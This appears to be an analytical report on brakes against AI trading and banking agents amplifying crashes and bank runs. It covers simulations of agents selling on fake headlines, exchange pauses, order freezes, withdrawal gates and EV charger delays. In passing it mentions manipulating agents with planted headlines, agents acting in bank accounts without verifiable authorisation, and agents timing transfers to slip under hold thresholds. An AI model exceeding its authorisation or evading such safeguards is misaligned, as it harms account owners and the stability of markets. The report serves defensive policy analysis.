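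Some of this independence was a mistake. The models mostly ignored what earlier trades had revealed and valued the asset by their own clue, at 70 after a good clue and 30 after a bad one. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had sold and the price had dropped from 50 to 15.52. A model with a bad clue still bought, because it valued the asset at 30. In the version with the slow price, herding would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions.

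The models did not herd often unless the prompt told them when herding was the best choice. When it did, they herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version. Telling a model to act as a professional trader who maximises profits for a firm made little difference. The four models (two versions of Claude, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro) are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly models react to the same information. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were more alike in pairs of models that rank higher on general benchmarks. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

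This matters because independent deviations cancel out in a crowd, while shared ones do not. Suppose each of N agents deviates from the sensible trade with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' deviations is ρ. The variance of the crowd's average deviation is then:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents increases, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so almost half the variance would remain no matter how many agents traded. If the agents had been independent, a hundred of them would have reduced the variance to 0.0002.

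The link between capability and correlation rests on only seven models, each of which appears in six of the 21 pairs. Weak models may also give more erratic answers, which would lower their correlation with any other model. But if the finding holds, spreading customers across several AI companies would protect a market less than one might hope.

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade one simulated asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the agents had accurate information, replacing random traders with agents brought the price closer to the true value. When every agent received eight comments per round, all saying that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, and nothing contradicted them, so this test is close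 to a worst case. Because agents with accurate information improved the price, a brake that stops agents whenever they agree would also stop them when they are right.

The two studies are compatible. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each trader had a separate clue, and the models mostly relied on it. If 400 agents read the same headline, they all have the same clue, and relying on it makes them all sell without copying one another. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this kind of similarity out of their study.

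Other simulations suggest that results for one model or mix of models are a poor guide to results for another. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found severe price bubbles in a market of agents running Llama 3.1, while agents running the newer Llama 3.3 priced the asset almost exactly right. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) mixed several models in small markets. Repeated runs of the same set-up produced anything from stable prices to repeated bubbles. Advanced models that valued the asset sensibly when trading with each other began to follow trends when they traded with trend-followers.

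Herding may also be hard to notice from a single account. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models an agent that sells a fixed fraction of its full position after each bad period. If the fraction is a quarter, the agent can have at most four bad periods in a row, because by then it has sold everything. More herding makes periods of stress last longer across the market, but an operator who looked only at its own agents would see short, harmless losses.

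Measurements from real markets would be more conclusive than any of these experiments. Economists have long had ways to measure herding in trading records, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had applied them to live trading by AI agents.

### What three models did with a headline

Wang and Saxena first measured how models trade and then built a market from the results. They used three models, gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini below). Each model managed 300 shares and received recent prices, its profit or loss, and either no news or one unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers created 108 situations by varying the stock, the latest price change and whether the position was already losing money, and asked each model about every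 situation three times.

They also tested four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The table shows how often each model chose to sell.

| News | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
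| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold in response to the SEC report, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Luna held its shares after the tweet and the Pentagon report, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. It did not show this caution with the press release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

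Testing trading agents with old hoaxes can be misleading, because someone who wants to fool them will write a new one. The original 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, and Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when given that version, mostly explaining that it was the 2013 hack or a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently remembered the event rather than judged the claim.

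Without news, the models differed more. Luna did not trade at all. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money. A model like DeepSeek can therefore worsen a fall that began elsewhere. Luna can only start a fall, because it did not trade in response to price changes alone.

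### How the simulated market works

The simulation covers one hour of trading. Every second, the price changes by λ × (shares bought − shares sold), plus a small random amount. In a calm market λ is $0.0004 per share, so one agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After a minute of large price swings, λ can rise fivefold, so the same sale can lower the price by 60 cents. This imitates the Flash Crash, when waiting orders disappeared as prices became more volatile.

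Value traders are the buyers who know that the stock is worth $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that, which in a calm market closes about 3% of the gap each second (80 × 0.0004 = 0.032). If nobody else sells, the price recovers half of a fall in about 21 seconds.

Each agent has its own turn within the 240-second cycle. The simulation normally looks up how often the AI model sold or bought in a similar situation and uses that frequency as the agent's probability of doing the same, instead of calling the model. Wang and Saxena checked this method by having Luna make more than 10,000 live decisions after a headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs with both methods.

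The simulations include three shocks, each starting ten minutes into the hour. The fake headline reaches 14 in 15 agents. In the sell program, the large seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In the outside crash, a larger program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without agents, the outside crash lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010.

A flash crash here means that the price falls at least 5% below the stock's value. The researchers ran most settings 50 times and used the same random price movements when comparing settings.

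### From 100 agents to 300

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300. The results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. The 300 agents owned 90,000 shares between them, and the sell program had sold more than that without causing a crash.

At the average pace of selling, value traders should absorb 200 agents' shares at about $3 below value. The rise in λ explains most of the rest of the fall. With λ held constant, no run with 200 agents crashed, although every run with 400 still did.

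After the headline, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 63% of their customers' shares at least 5% below value. Anyone who had sold the stock short (borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price) before posting the headline would have made a profit without hacking any of the agents.

In the other two shocks, the effect depended on the model. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the sell program led to a flash crash in 94% of runs. Gemini agents caused a flash crash in 58% of runs, but only with 600 agents. In the outside crash, DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800. Luna agents changed nothing because they did not react to prices.

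The figures for Gemini are much less certain than the others. Each of its selling probabilities comes from nine answers, few of which were decisions to sell on price alone. When the researchers redrew these answers at random, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. In the same check, DeepSeek's 17.3% varied only from 15.8% to 18.1%.

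### The brakes compared

The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Brake | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no brake | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| News corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
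| Order freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

**The exchange pause** is a simplified Limit Up-Limit Down, with a band 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. It did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the agents' sales take four minutes and the average falls along with the price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the price is still above the bottom of the band, $91.96. The band did prevent the very lowest prices, which is probably why the average fall was 8.2% rather than 9.6%.

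The real rule might do slightly better because its reference price changes in steps and lags a little further behind. But the simulated stock is thinly traded, and most such stocks have a 10% band, which the price would have been even less likely to reach. In the outside crash, which was faster, trading paused twice per run on average, and the pauses prevented roughly half of the damage the agents added.

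**News corroboration** means that an agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. This worked perfectly against the fake headline because the simulation included no second source. It did not help with the other two shocks, in which agents reacted to prices. The check also has to work for nearly every agent, since the market crashed in 88% of runs when it failed for half of the 400. In real markets, a second news site may copy the first. Checking that a source looks genuine would probably not have stopped any of the four real hoaxes, which came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service.

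**Hard limits** operate outside the AI model. One caps each agent's position at 300 shares, and the other bars an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The limits prevented agents from worsening the outside crash, because the agents had to stop before they could add much to the selling. They were less effective against the headline, since many agents sold before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

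Even the order freeze did not prevent the collapses caused by stop-losses set at the same 3%. Brokers carry out stop-loss sales without consulting the agent, so the freeze did not block these sales, and the price collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash.

**The order freeze** was the most effective single brake. It stops all new orders from agents for ten minutes if the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations of a calm minute's price change. Ordinary software checks the price, so the freeze does not have to wait for an AI model to respond. It took effect before most of the agents' sell orders arrived.

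Like Korea's sidecar, the freeze stops only computer-placed orders, but it blocks purchases as well as sales. Blocking purchases does little harm in the simulation because value traders do most of the buying. It would do more harm in a market where agents or other automated traders were the main buyers.

All 400 simulated agents had the freeze. In practice, every operator or broker would have to install it, and agents without it would keep selling.

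### False halts

The freeze also stopped agents when nothing was wrong, because their ordinary trading could move the price enough to trigger it. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so Gemini agents could not trade for an average of about 24 minutes per calm hour. Raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations reduced the false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek agents and 1.5 for Gemini agents. At that threshold, the freeze and hard limits together still kept every price fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

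A freeze this sensitive would probably annoy customers, and brokers might loosen it, as Citigroup did with one of its controls in 2020. Someone could also set it off on purpose by selling a modest number of shares in a thinly traded stock.

Wang and Saxena lowered a simulated stock's true value by 8% to test whether a freeze would trap investors when the price should fall. Without brakes, 400 agents pushed the price a further 9.6 to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. However, the simulated value traders know the new value at once, whereas nobody does after real bad news, and an investor who cannot sell for ten minutes may lose more.

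### Speed, spread and smaller orders

Faster agents made the crashes worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the outside crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. They noticed the fall sooner and sold before value traders had absorbed the earlier sales. The danger may therefore grow as AI models become faster, even if their judgement does not change. The freeze and hard limits still worked at this speed because they do not depend on how fast agents decide.

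Spreading out the agents' decisions made crashes less frequent. In one test, each agent had its own decision cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds. The headline then crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, but still crashed it in 97% of runs with 600 agents. Real agents do not share a clock, so this test is probably more realistic than the main version, whose results may overstate the danger for a given number of agents.

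Splitting each sale into smaller orders, which works like a throttle on each agent, had a similar effect. With 200 agents, about 90% of headline runs crashed if each agent sold in one order. Splitting the sale into two equal orders cut the share to 13 to 17%, and splitting it into four cut it to zero. With 400 agents or more, every run crashed whether or not the agents split their sales. Spreading and splitting raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but a designer who relies on them has to guess how many agents there will be.

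Making the agents more varied was no more reliable. Markets with a mix of all three models crashed after the headline about as often as those with a single model, although the mix deepened the outside crash less. The researchers also gave agents five investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this reduced crashes to 4% of headline runs, but with 400 the market still crashed every time. With the personalities, one of which followed price trends, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a crash in every run, which they had never done without them.

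It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every headline run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. The comparison makes a crash look easier than it is, because the average Robinhood account is much smaller than a simulated one. The 1,500 simulated agents own $45 million of shares in one company, equal to 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts.

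### What the simulation leaves out

*Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, argues that such simulations are better for producing hypotheses than for predicting what a market will do. Several features of this simulation could change how the brakes rank.

The simulated market contains only one stock, so a fall cannot spread to other shares and traders cannot avoid a brake by selling something else. The agents are also simpler than many products. They answer a single prompt and usually sell everything at once, whereas real products may have several models that check one another or ask the customer first. A more elaborate prompt, with analysts' summaries and a warning from a risk manager, did not stop DeepSeek or Luna from selling on bad news. The researchers did not test any broker's actual product.

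The most important simplification is probably how the buyers behave. Value traders never doubt the stock's value, never run out of money and, unlike many buyers in the Flash Crash, never leave the market, so the price always recovers once the selling ends. The size of the crash also depends on how many value traders there are. With half as many, the outside crash reached 18.4% without agents and 31.6% with 400 agents. But this doesn't test what happens when buyers leave halfway through a fall.

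In the simulation, the value traders never leave, so a pause cannot bring buyers back the way the five-second pause of 2010 may have. This biases the simulation somewhat against the exchange pause.

The simulation may also overstate the benefits of the order freeze. The simulated agents react to news, prices and their own losses, but they have no information about the freeze, so they cannot rush to sell before it takes effect (the magnet effect). A real agent could find the rule in its broker's documentation, and a freeze that begins after a small fall would give it a reason to sell at the first sign of trouble. A simulation could test this by adding the rule to the agents' prompts and querying the models again.

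### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The simulation will put AI models in the role of portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). The partners want to know how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

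A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* adds two aims more relevant to pauses and throttles: to examine whether agents amplify a shock when markets are under stress, and to explore unnamed interventions that could change their behaviour. Since the project studies how managers divide money among investments, it may reveal more about slow shifts between assets than about a sale that takes four minutes. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. When BIS last updated the project's page, on 4 June 2026, the work was still in progress and the page contained no results.

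## Withdrawal gates and payment delays when money leaves fast

When many investors sell a share, its price falls until buyers return. Bank deposits have no such correction, because a bank owes every depositor the full amount. The first to withdraw get all their money and the last may get less, so even depositors who think a bank is sound have a reason to withdraw if they expect others to.

### Silicon Valley Bank

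Silicon Valley Bank served mostly technology and life science companies, and most of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers. The bank had put much of this money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, its parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together that was about 85% of deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. Deposits left more than 30 times as fast as at Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over 16 days and failed in 2008.

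Silicon Valley Bank's managers expected to lose $100 billion on 10 March, but California's banking regulator closed the bank before the payments went out. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate that customers had already requested the payments, in testimony quoted in Coinspeaker's *SVB Customers Tried to Withdraw All of Bank's Deposits in Final Days*.

The end of the business day gave the bank an unplanned pause, but it was poorly prepared to use it. It had not arranged suitable collateral for borrowing from the discount window, the Fed's lending facility for banks, and had not tested its access in 2022. The Fed concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

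Such pauses are becoming rarer. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds at any hour. The largest US instant payment network raised its limit to $10 million per payment that year.

### What agents would change

A run takes time because people have to hear the news, decide what to do and log in. An agent with access to an account could do all this while its owner sleeps. It could also move money when there is no bad news. According to an article in Fintech Takes, an order to top up a checking account whenever it drops below $100 is simple to follow, but an agent might interpret an order to maximise interest income in unpredictable ways.

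McKinsey's *The end of inertia* estimates that European banks' interest margins could shrink by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points if 10 to 20% of consumers let AI agents move spare cash to the best rate. Losing these cheap deposits slowly would mainly hurt profits, but a bank would face a run if many agents moved money within the same hour. Insured depositors have little reason to flee from a rumour, but they still gain by moving to a better rate.

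Suppose a bank can pay out $1.5 billion immediately and needs three hours to borrow more. If customers withdraw $2 billion evenly over eight hours, the cash lasts six hours and the loan arrives in time. If agents withdraw the same $2 billion evenly over ten minutes, the cash runs out after seven and a half minutes. The bank's assets and total withdrawals are the same in both cases.

Barr (2026), in *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech given as a Fed governor on 16 November, warned of agents that notice a better yield or a sign of strain and move deposits automatically. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern that banks and regulators would have less time to respond. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), Barr thought a run could take only minutes. Barr proposed checks that the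 customer has consented to each specific action, as well as technical limits on what an agent can do. In May, Bloomberg's editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) had called for guardrails.

Technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Meta's Muse or any other agent will sweep up consumers' deposits soon, according to Crosman (2026) in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*. Banks are one of the hurdles. International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reported in October that US banks were limiting what agents could do.

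Banks probably cannot keep agents out completely. Barr said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. A bank that wanted to delay only agents' withdrawals would therefore have the same labelling problem as a stock exchange that wanted to halt only computer-placed orders.

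### Simulated depositors

It is uncertain whether AI agents would run on a bank, and simulations have produced conflicting results. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with 15 AI depositors who decided over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank paid them first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal could weaken it. The bank would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of 35 simulations. With four of the seven AI models, it failed every time.

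Fu and colleagues then let depositors form a coalition whose members could withdraw their money only after giving notice. Failures dropped to 26%. Depositors imposed this withdrawal gate on themselves, and it worked when enough joined before withdrawals began to weaken the bank. Paying depositors to stay helped less. The payments added to the bank's debts, and depositors received them only if the bank survived.

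Venture capital investors and their companies coordinated in pulling their money out of Silicon Valley Bank. AI agents that can communicate with one another might do the same.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reached a more reassuring result by comparing language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. The language models were less prone to runs than the Q-learning algorithms, but they behaved less uniformly and less predictably. According to the ECB's account of the work, a model's prediction of what other investors would do drove its decision to redeem its investment, and when economic conditions were good, fewer models predicted that others would redeem.

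The two findings are compatible. Fu and colleagues set their bank's finances so that its survival depended on what the depositors did, so the 77% is not a forecast for a typical bank. All 15 depositors also ran on the same model.

An agent's prompt may affect its behavior as much as the underlying model does. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses a prompt telling the model that it is simulating a depositor "during a possible bank run" and that insurance does not cover the deposit. An agent told only to look after its owner's savings would not start with either assumption.

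### Gates on money market funds

Fu and colleagues tested only voluntary commitments. The best evidence on compulsory gates comes from US money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many companies use like a bank account. Prime funds, which lend to companies and banks, held about $1 trillion before the pandemic, according to *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021).

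Investors had fled these funds in 2008. In 2014 the SEC adopted a rule, in force from 2016, that relied on a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, US government debt and other holdings that the fund can turn into cash within five business days. If they fell below 30% of total assets, the fund's board could do either or both of the following:

- charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%;
- stop withdrawals for up to ten business days.

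If the percentage fell below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided against it. Funds published the percentage on their websites every day, so any investor could see when a fund was approaching the threshold.

In March 2020, prime money market funds open to institutional investors lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks. Li and colleagues compared withdrawals from funds with more and less liquid assets, and found evidence that the possibility of gates and fees had made the run worse. Each withdrawal brought a fund closer to the point where it could impose them, which gave the remaining investors more reason to leave. Critics blamed the same magnet effect for China's stock market closures in 2016.

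No fund imposed a gate or a fee, and only one institutional prime fund fell below 30%. Any harm therefore came from the expectation of a gate.

The rule also discouraged managers from using the cash they had set aside for a run. Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $40 million is liquid, and investors withdraw $15 million. If the manager pays them from the liquid assets, $25 million of the remaining $85 million is liquid, or 29%, and the fund falls below the rule's threshold. If the manager sells some of the fund's less liquid assets instead, the liquid share rises to 47%. BIS's *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* found that managers mostly sold their less liquid assets during the run, which may have worsened the shortage of cash across the market.

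The gates were probably not the main cause. A fund with few liquid assets is riskier in a crisis even without a gate, so some investors would have left it first anyway. Companies were also raising cash from every source that month. *Money Market Funds during the March-April*, a report by IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, says only that possible fees and gates "may have accelerated outflows".

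The Fed ended the run by lending to banks that bought assets from money market funds, so the funds could pay investors without selling at distressed prices. It announced the lending on 18 March. Using records of individual loans, Li and colleagues found that the lending stabilised the prime funds.

In July 2023, the SEC removed funds' power to stop withdrawals temporarily, though a fund that is closing permanently may still suspend them. It also ended the link between fees and weekly liquid assets, and raised the required minimum of those assets from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible.

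The new fee is meant to make departing investors cover the costs they cause. If investors withdraw a net $60 million from a $1 billion fund and raising the money costs 0.2%, those who leave pay the $120,000 that would otherwise fall on those who stay. Investors cannot easily avoid the fee by leaving early, because it depends on the same day's withdrawals and everyone who leaves that day pays it. But even a well-designed fee can be unpopular, and several managers closed or converted their institutional prime funds before this one took effect in October 2024.

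### Transfer limits and holds on suspicious payments

Many banks already slow individual payments, mostly to prevent fraud. The most common tool is a daily limit on what a customer can send online. The UK's Faster Payments system carries up to £1 million per payment, but many banks allow their retail customers much less. A limit of £25,000 a day would make an agent take four days to move £100,000. But it would do little to slow a run on a bank with many small accounts, since a million customers could still withdraw £25 billion on the first day.

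Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer orders it. Previously they had to complete it by the end of the next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must also tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

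It is hard to tell how much this has helped. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports that UK losses to scams in which victims make the payment themselves fell by 2% in 2024, then rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Banks also had to start refunding most victims in October 2024, three weeks before the new power took effect, so even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to that power.

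A bank could not lawfully use this power to slow a run, because withdrawing savings out of fear is not fraud. It might still delay some agents' payments by mistake, since thousands of customers suddenly sending most of their savings to the same new account could look much like a scam.

Singapore's rule is closer to a brake on bank runs, though it is also meant to stop scams. Since October 2025, when more than half the balance of an account holding at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours, the main retail banks have held further online transfers for 24 hours or rejected them. An agent could move S$30,000 out of an account with S$80,000 without triggering the rule. If it tried to send another S$15,000 the same day, the total would reach 56% of the balance, and the bank would hold or reject the second transfer.

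The trigger is based on the amount moved, so it works at any speed, whether a person or an agent is moving the money. But an agent that knows the rule can move 49% of the account's balance and wait a day. If every depositor's agent did this, the bank would lose almost half its deposits without triggering a hold. By comparison, Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits on the first day of its run.

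No published figures seem to isolate the effect of Singapore's hold. Scam losses there fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, before the hold began. Singapore's banks also let customers lock part of their savings against online transfers and unlock it only through a slower route, such as visiting a branch. Depositors choose this gate in advance, as in the simulated coalition, but each does so individually.

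### Who may stop withdrawals from a bank

A fund's board could impose a gate because investors had agreed to this when they bought shares. A bank has much less freedom, because the balance of a current account is a debt that it must repay on demand. A US bank that refuses to pay can expect its regulator to close it. The terms of US savings accounts normally let the bank require seven days' notice of a withdrawal, but banks hardly ever do this because everyone would then know they were short of cash.

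The state or federal authority that chartered a US bank can close it and appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to take over. A 1933 law also lets the president stop banks in the Federal Reserve System from doing business during an emergency, except as the Treasury permits.

In the European Union, the authority responsible for failing banks can suspend a bank's payments once it judges that the bank is failing or likely to fail. The suspension can include deposits, but it must end by midnight at the end of the next business day. National law may let depositors withdraw a daily amount in the meantime. Because someone has to assess the bank before using these powers, they suit a weekend rescue better than a run that lasts ten minutes.

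Governments have gone further when a whole banking system was in danger. In June 2015 Greece closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. The limit prevented a collapse, but some restrictions on moving money lasted until 2019.

A stop at one bank can frighten customers of others. In February 1933 Michigan's governor closed the state's banks for eight days. Depositors in other states feared their banks would be next and withdrew money, and one state after another imposed its own restrictions. President Roosevelt's national closure in March ended the panic. It covered every bank, so nobody could gain by moving money to another. The government also inspected banks before letting them reopen, and that assurance may have mattered more than the closure itself. People soon brought back much of the cash they had taken out.

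The closing of Silicon Valley Bank had an effect similar to Michigan's. Another US bank, Signature, then lost $17.8 billion, according to a congressional hearing record. Small business owners told an Ohio senator they were worried about making payroll. The government protected all deposits at both banks that weekend, including those above the insurance limit.

Agents could spread this kind of alarm faster. An agent may read that one bank has stopped withdrawals and check whether its owner's bank has similar customers or investments. It might also mistake an ordinary fraud hold on its own transfer for a sign that the bank is running out of money.

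### Gates, fees, delays and loans compared

| Measure | What happens to people who want to leave | Reason to leave before it applies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | They have to wait until it lifts | Strong, if they can see it coming | A rescue or an orderly closure before it lifts |
| Fee | They can leave but pay for it | Weak, if it only covers the cost they cause | A quick and fair estimate of that cost |
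| Delay or throttle | They get their money later | Moderate, and weaker if the wait is short | Something useful happening in the meantime |
| Central bank loan | They get their money at once | Weakest, if they trust that the loan is available | Good collateral and a lender that can act in time |

Only the loan lets depositors withdraw their money on demand, which removes most of their reason to run. However, it cannot rescue a bank whose losses exceed its capital, and banks that can count on it may take more risk. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) lists central bank funding alongside wider deposit insurance, more equity and more liquid assets, and notes that each has undesirable side effects.

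Withdrawal fees suit funds better than banks. A fund's shares can lose value, so a fee puts the cost of withdrawals on the investors who leave. But a bank promises to repay a current account in full, so depositors might treat a sudden 1% charge as the first sign of default. A small fee might still deter agents that move deposits to earn higher interest. Moving money from an account that pays 4% to one that pays 4.5% gains about 0.04% in a month, so a 0.1% fee would take more than two months to earn back.

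A delay is most useful when it gives a bank time to borrow. In the earlier example, the bank had $1.5 billion in cash and needed three hours to borrow more. If it could limit total withdrawals to $400 million an hour, it would pay out $1.2 billion in that time and still have cash when the loan arrived. Without the loan, the same limit would only postpone the failure by a few hours.

No bank appears to use such a limit on its total outflow for ordinary deposits. The limit would need a legal basis, because it would delay payments the bank owes on demand, and it would have to exempt wages and other urgent payments. It would also have to be hard for outsiders to observe, or agents would rush to withdraw before others did.

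Banks can also try to persuade depositors to stay. *Bank Run, Interrupted*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, shows simulated depositors a viral post about a bank in trouble and then a randomly chosen message from the bank. It feeds their answers into a model of how withdrawals spread through a network. The simulated depositors represent people, and a personal message may well reassure people. An AI agent moving its owner's money may never pass that message on. To leave the money there, it would probably need facts it can check, such as whether the deposit is insured and whether the central bank has agreed to lend to the bank.

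## Randomised delay in electric car chargers

Since June 2022, new home and workplace chargers for electric cars in Great Britain have had to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before charging. This keeps large numbers of chargers from switching on in the same second. The delay normally applies every time a car charges, so nobody has to detect an emergency first.

### Why chargers start together

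Many electricity tariffs are cheaper at night, and owners set their chargers to start when the cheap rate begins. If half a million 7-kilowatt chargers all start at 12:30 a.m., demand jumps by 3.5 gigawatts at once.

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When demand jumps, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz. If it drops too far, automatic relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid. A sudden rise in demand lowers the frequency much as suddenly losing a power station of the same size would. Britain's grid operator plans for a sudden loss of about 1.8 gigawatts, and the chargers would cause a jump nearly twice that size.

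Operators could at least prepare for a jump in demand that came at the same time every night. They would have less warning if software moved charging to follow a price that changed at short notice, as AI agents that manage a household's energy might do.

If the same chargers start evenly over 600 seconds, about 833 start each second and add 5.8 megawatts. Random delays spread the starts almost this evenly because there are so many chargers. The number starting in a given second would typically differ from the average by about 29 chargers, or 0.2 megawatts, and even the busiest second would probably add less than 7 megawatts. The chargers don't need to communicate with one another or with a central computer.

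### What the law requires

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require each charger to draw a new random delay, to the nearest second, every time it is about to start. The default maximum is 600 seconds, but chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. With a maximum of 1,800 seconds, half a million chargers would add only about 1.9 megawatts each second.

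The delay also applies when a charger is about to raise or lower its power. This should prevent the rise in grid frequency that would occur if chargers all stopped in the same second when the cheap rate ends.

Owners can cancel the delay, for example if they need the car soon. A charger also skips it while providing certain services to the grid, which may need an immediate response.

Under the same regulations, chargers come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., though owners can change or remove them. The presets move charging away from the busiest times, but they could also lead many chargers to start at exactly 10 p.m. The random delay partly corrects this problem, which cheap tariffs also cause.

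Because the delay does not depend on a threshold, it cannot cause a magnet effect. The drawback is that everyone waits, five minutes on average, even on nights when the grid could easily have handled the load. The delay makes almost no difference if the car is parked until morning.

### What a ten-minute delay leaves unsolved

After ten minutes, all 500,000 chargers are running and demand is still 3.5 gigawatts higher. The delay gives power stations and batteries time to respond, but they have to supply the full amount. A cable that cannot supply every charger in a street at once will still overload, but a few minutes later.

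A delay lowers the peak only if it is long compared with the time a car takes to charge. If each car needs two hours and the chargers start at random times over four hours, at most about half run at once. The peak falls to about 1.75 gigawatts, and every car is still charged within six hours.

The delay also fails if owners turn it off. The UK government's consultation document *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) reports that the 2021 rules were meant to let owners cancel the delay for one charging session at a time, but some companies read them as allowing owners to disable it permanently. If a tenth of the half million owners did so, 50,000 chargers would still start together and add 350 megawatts at once. If half did, the jump would be 1.75 gigawatts, close to the largest loss the grid operator plans for.

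The statistics of random delays therefore give reliable support for this brake, but it is uncertain how many chargers apply the delays. That depends on how manufacturers interpret the rules and what owners choose.

### Heat pumps, batteries and power cuts

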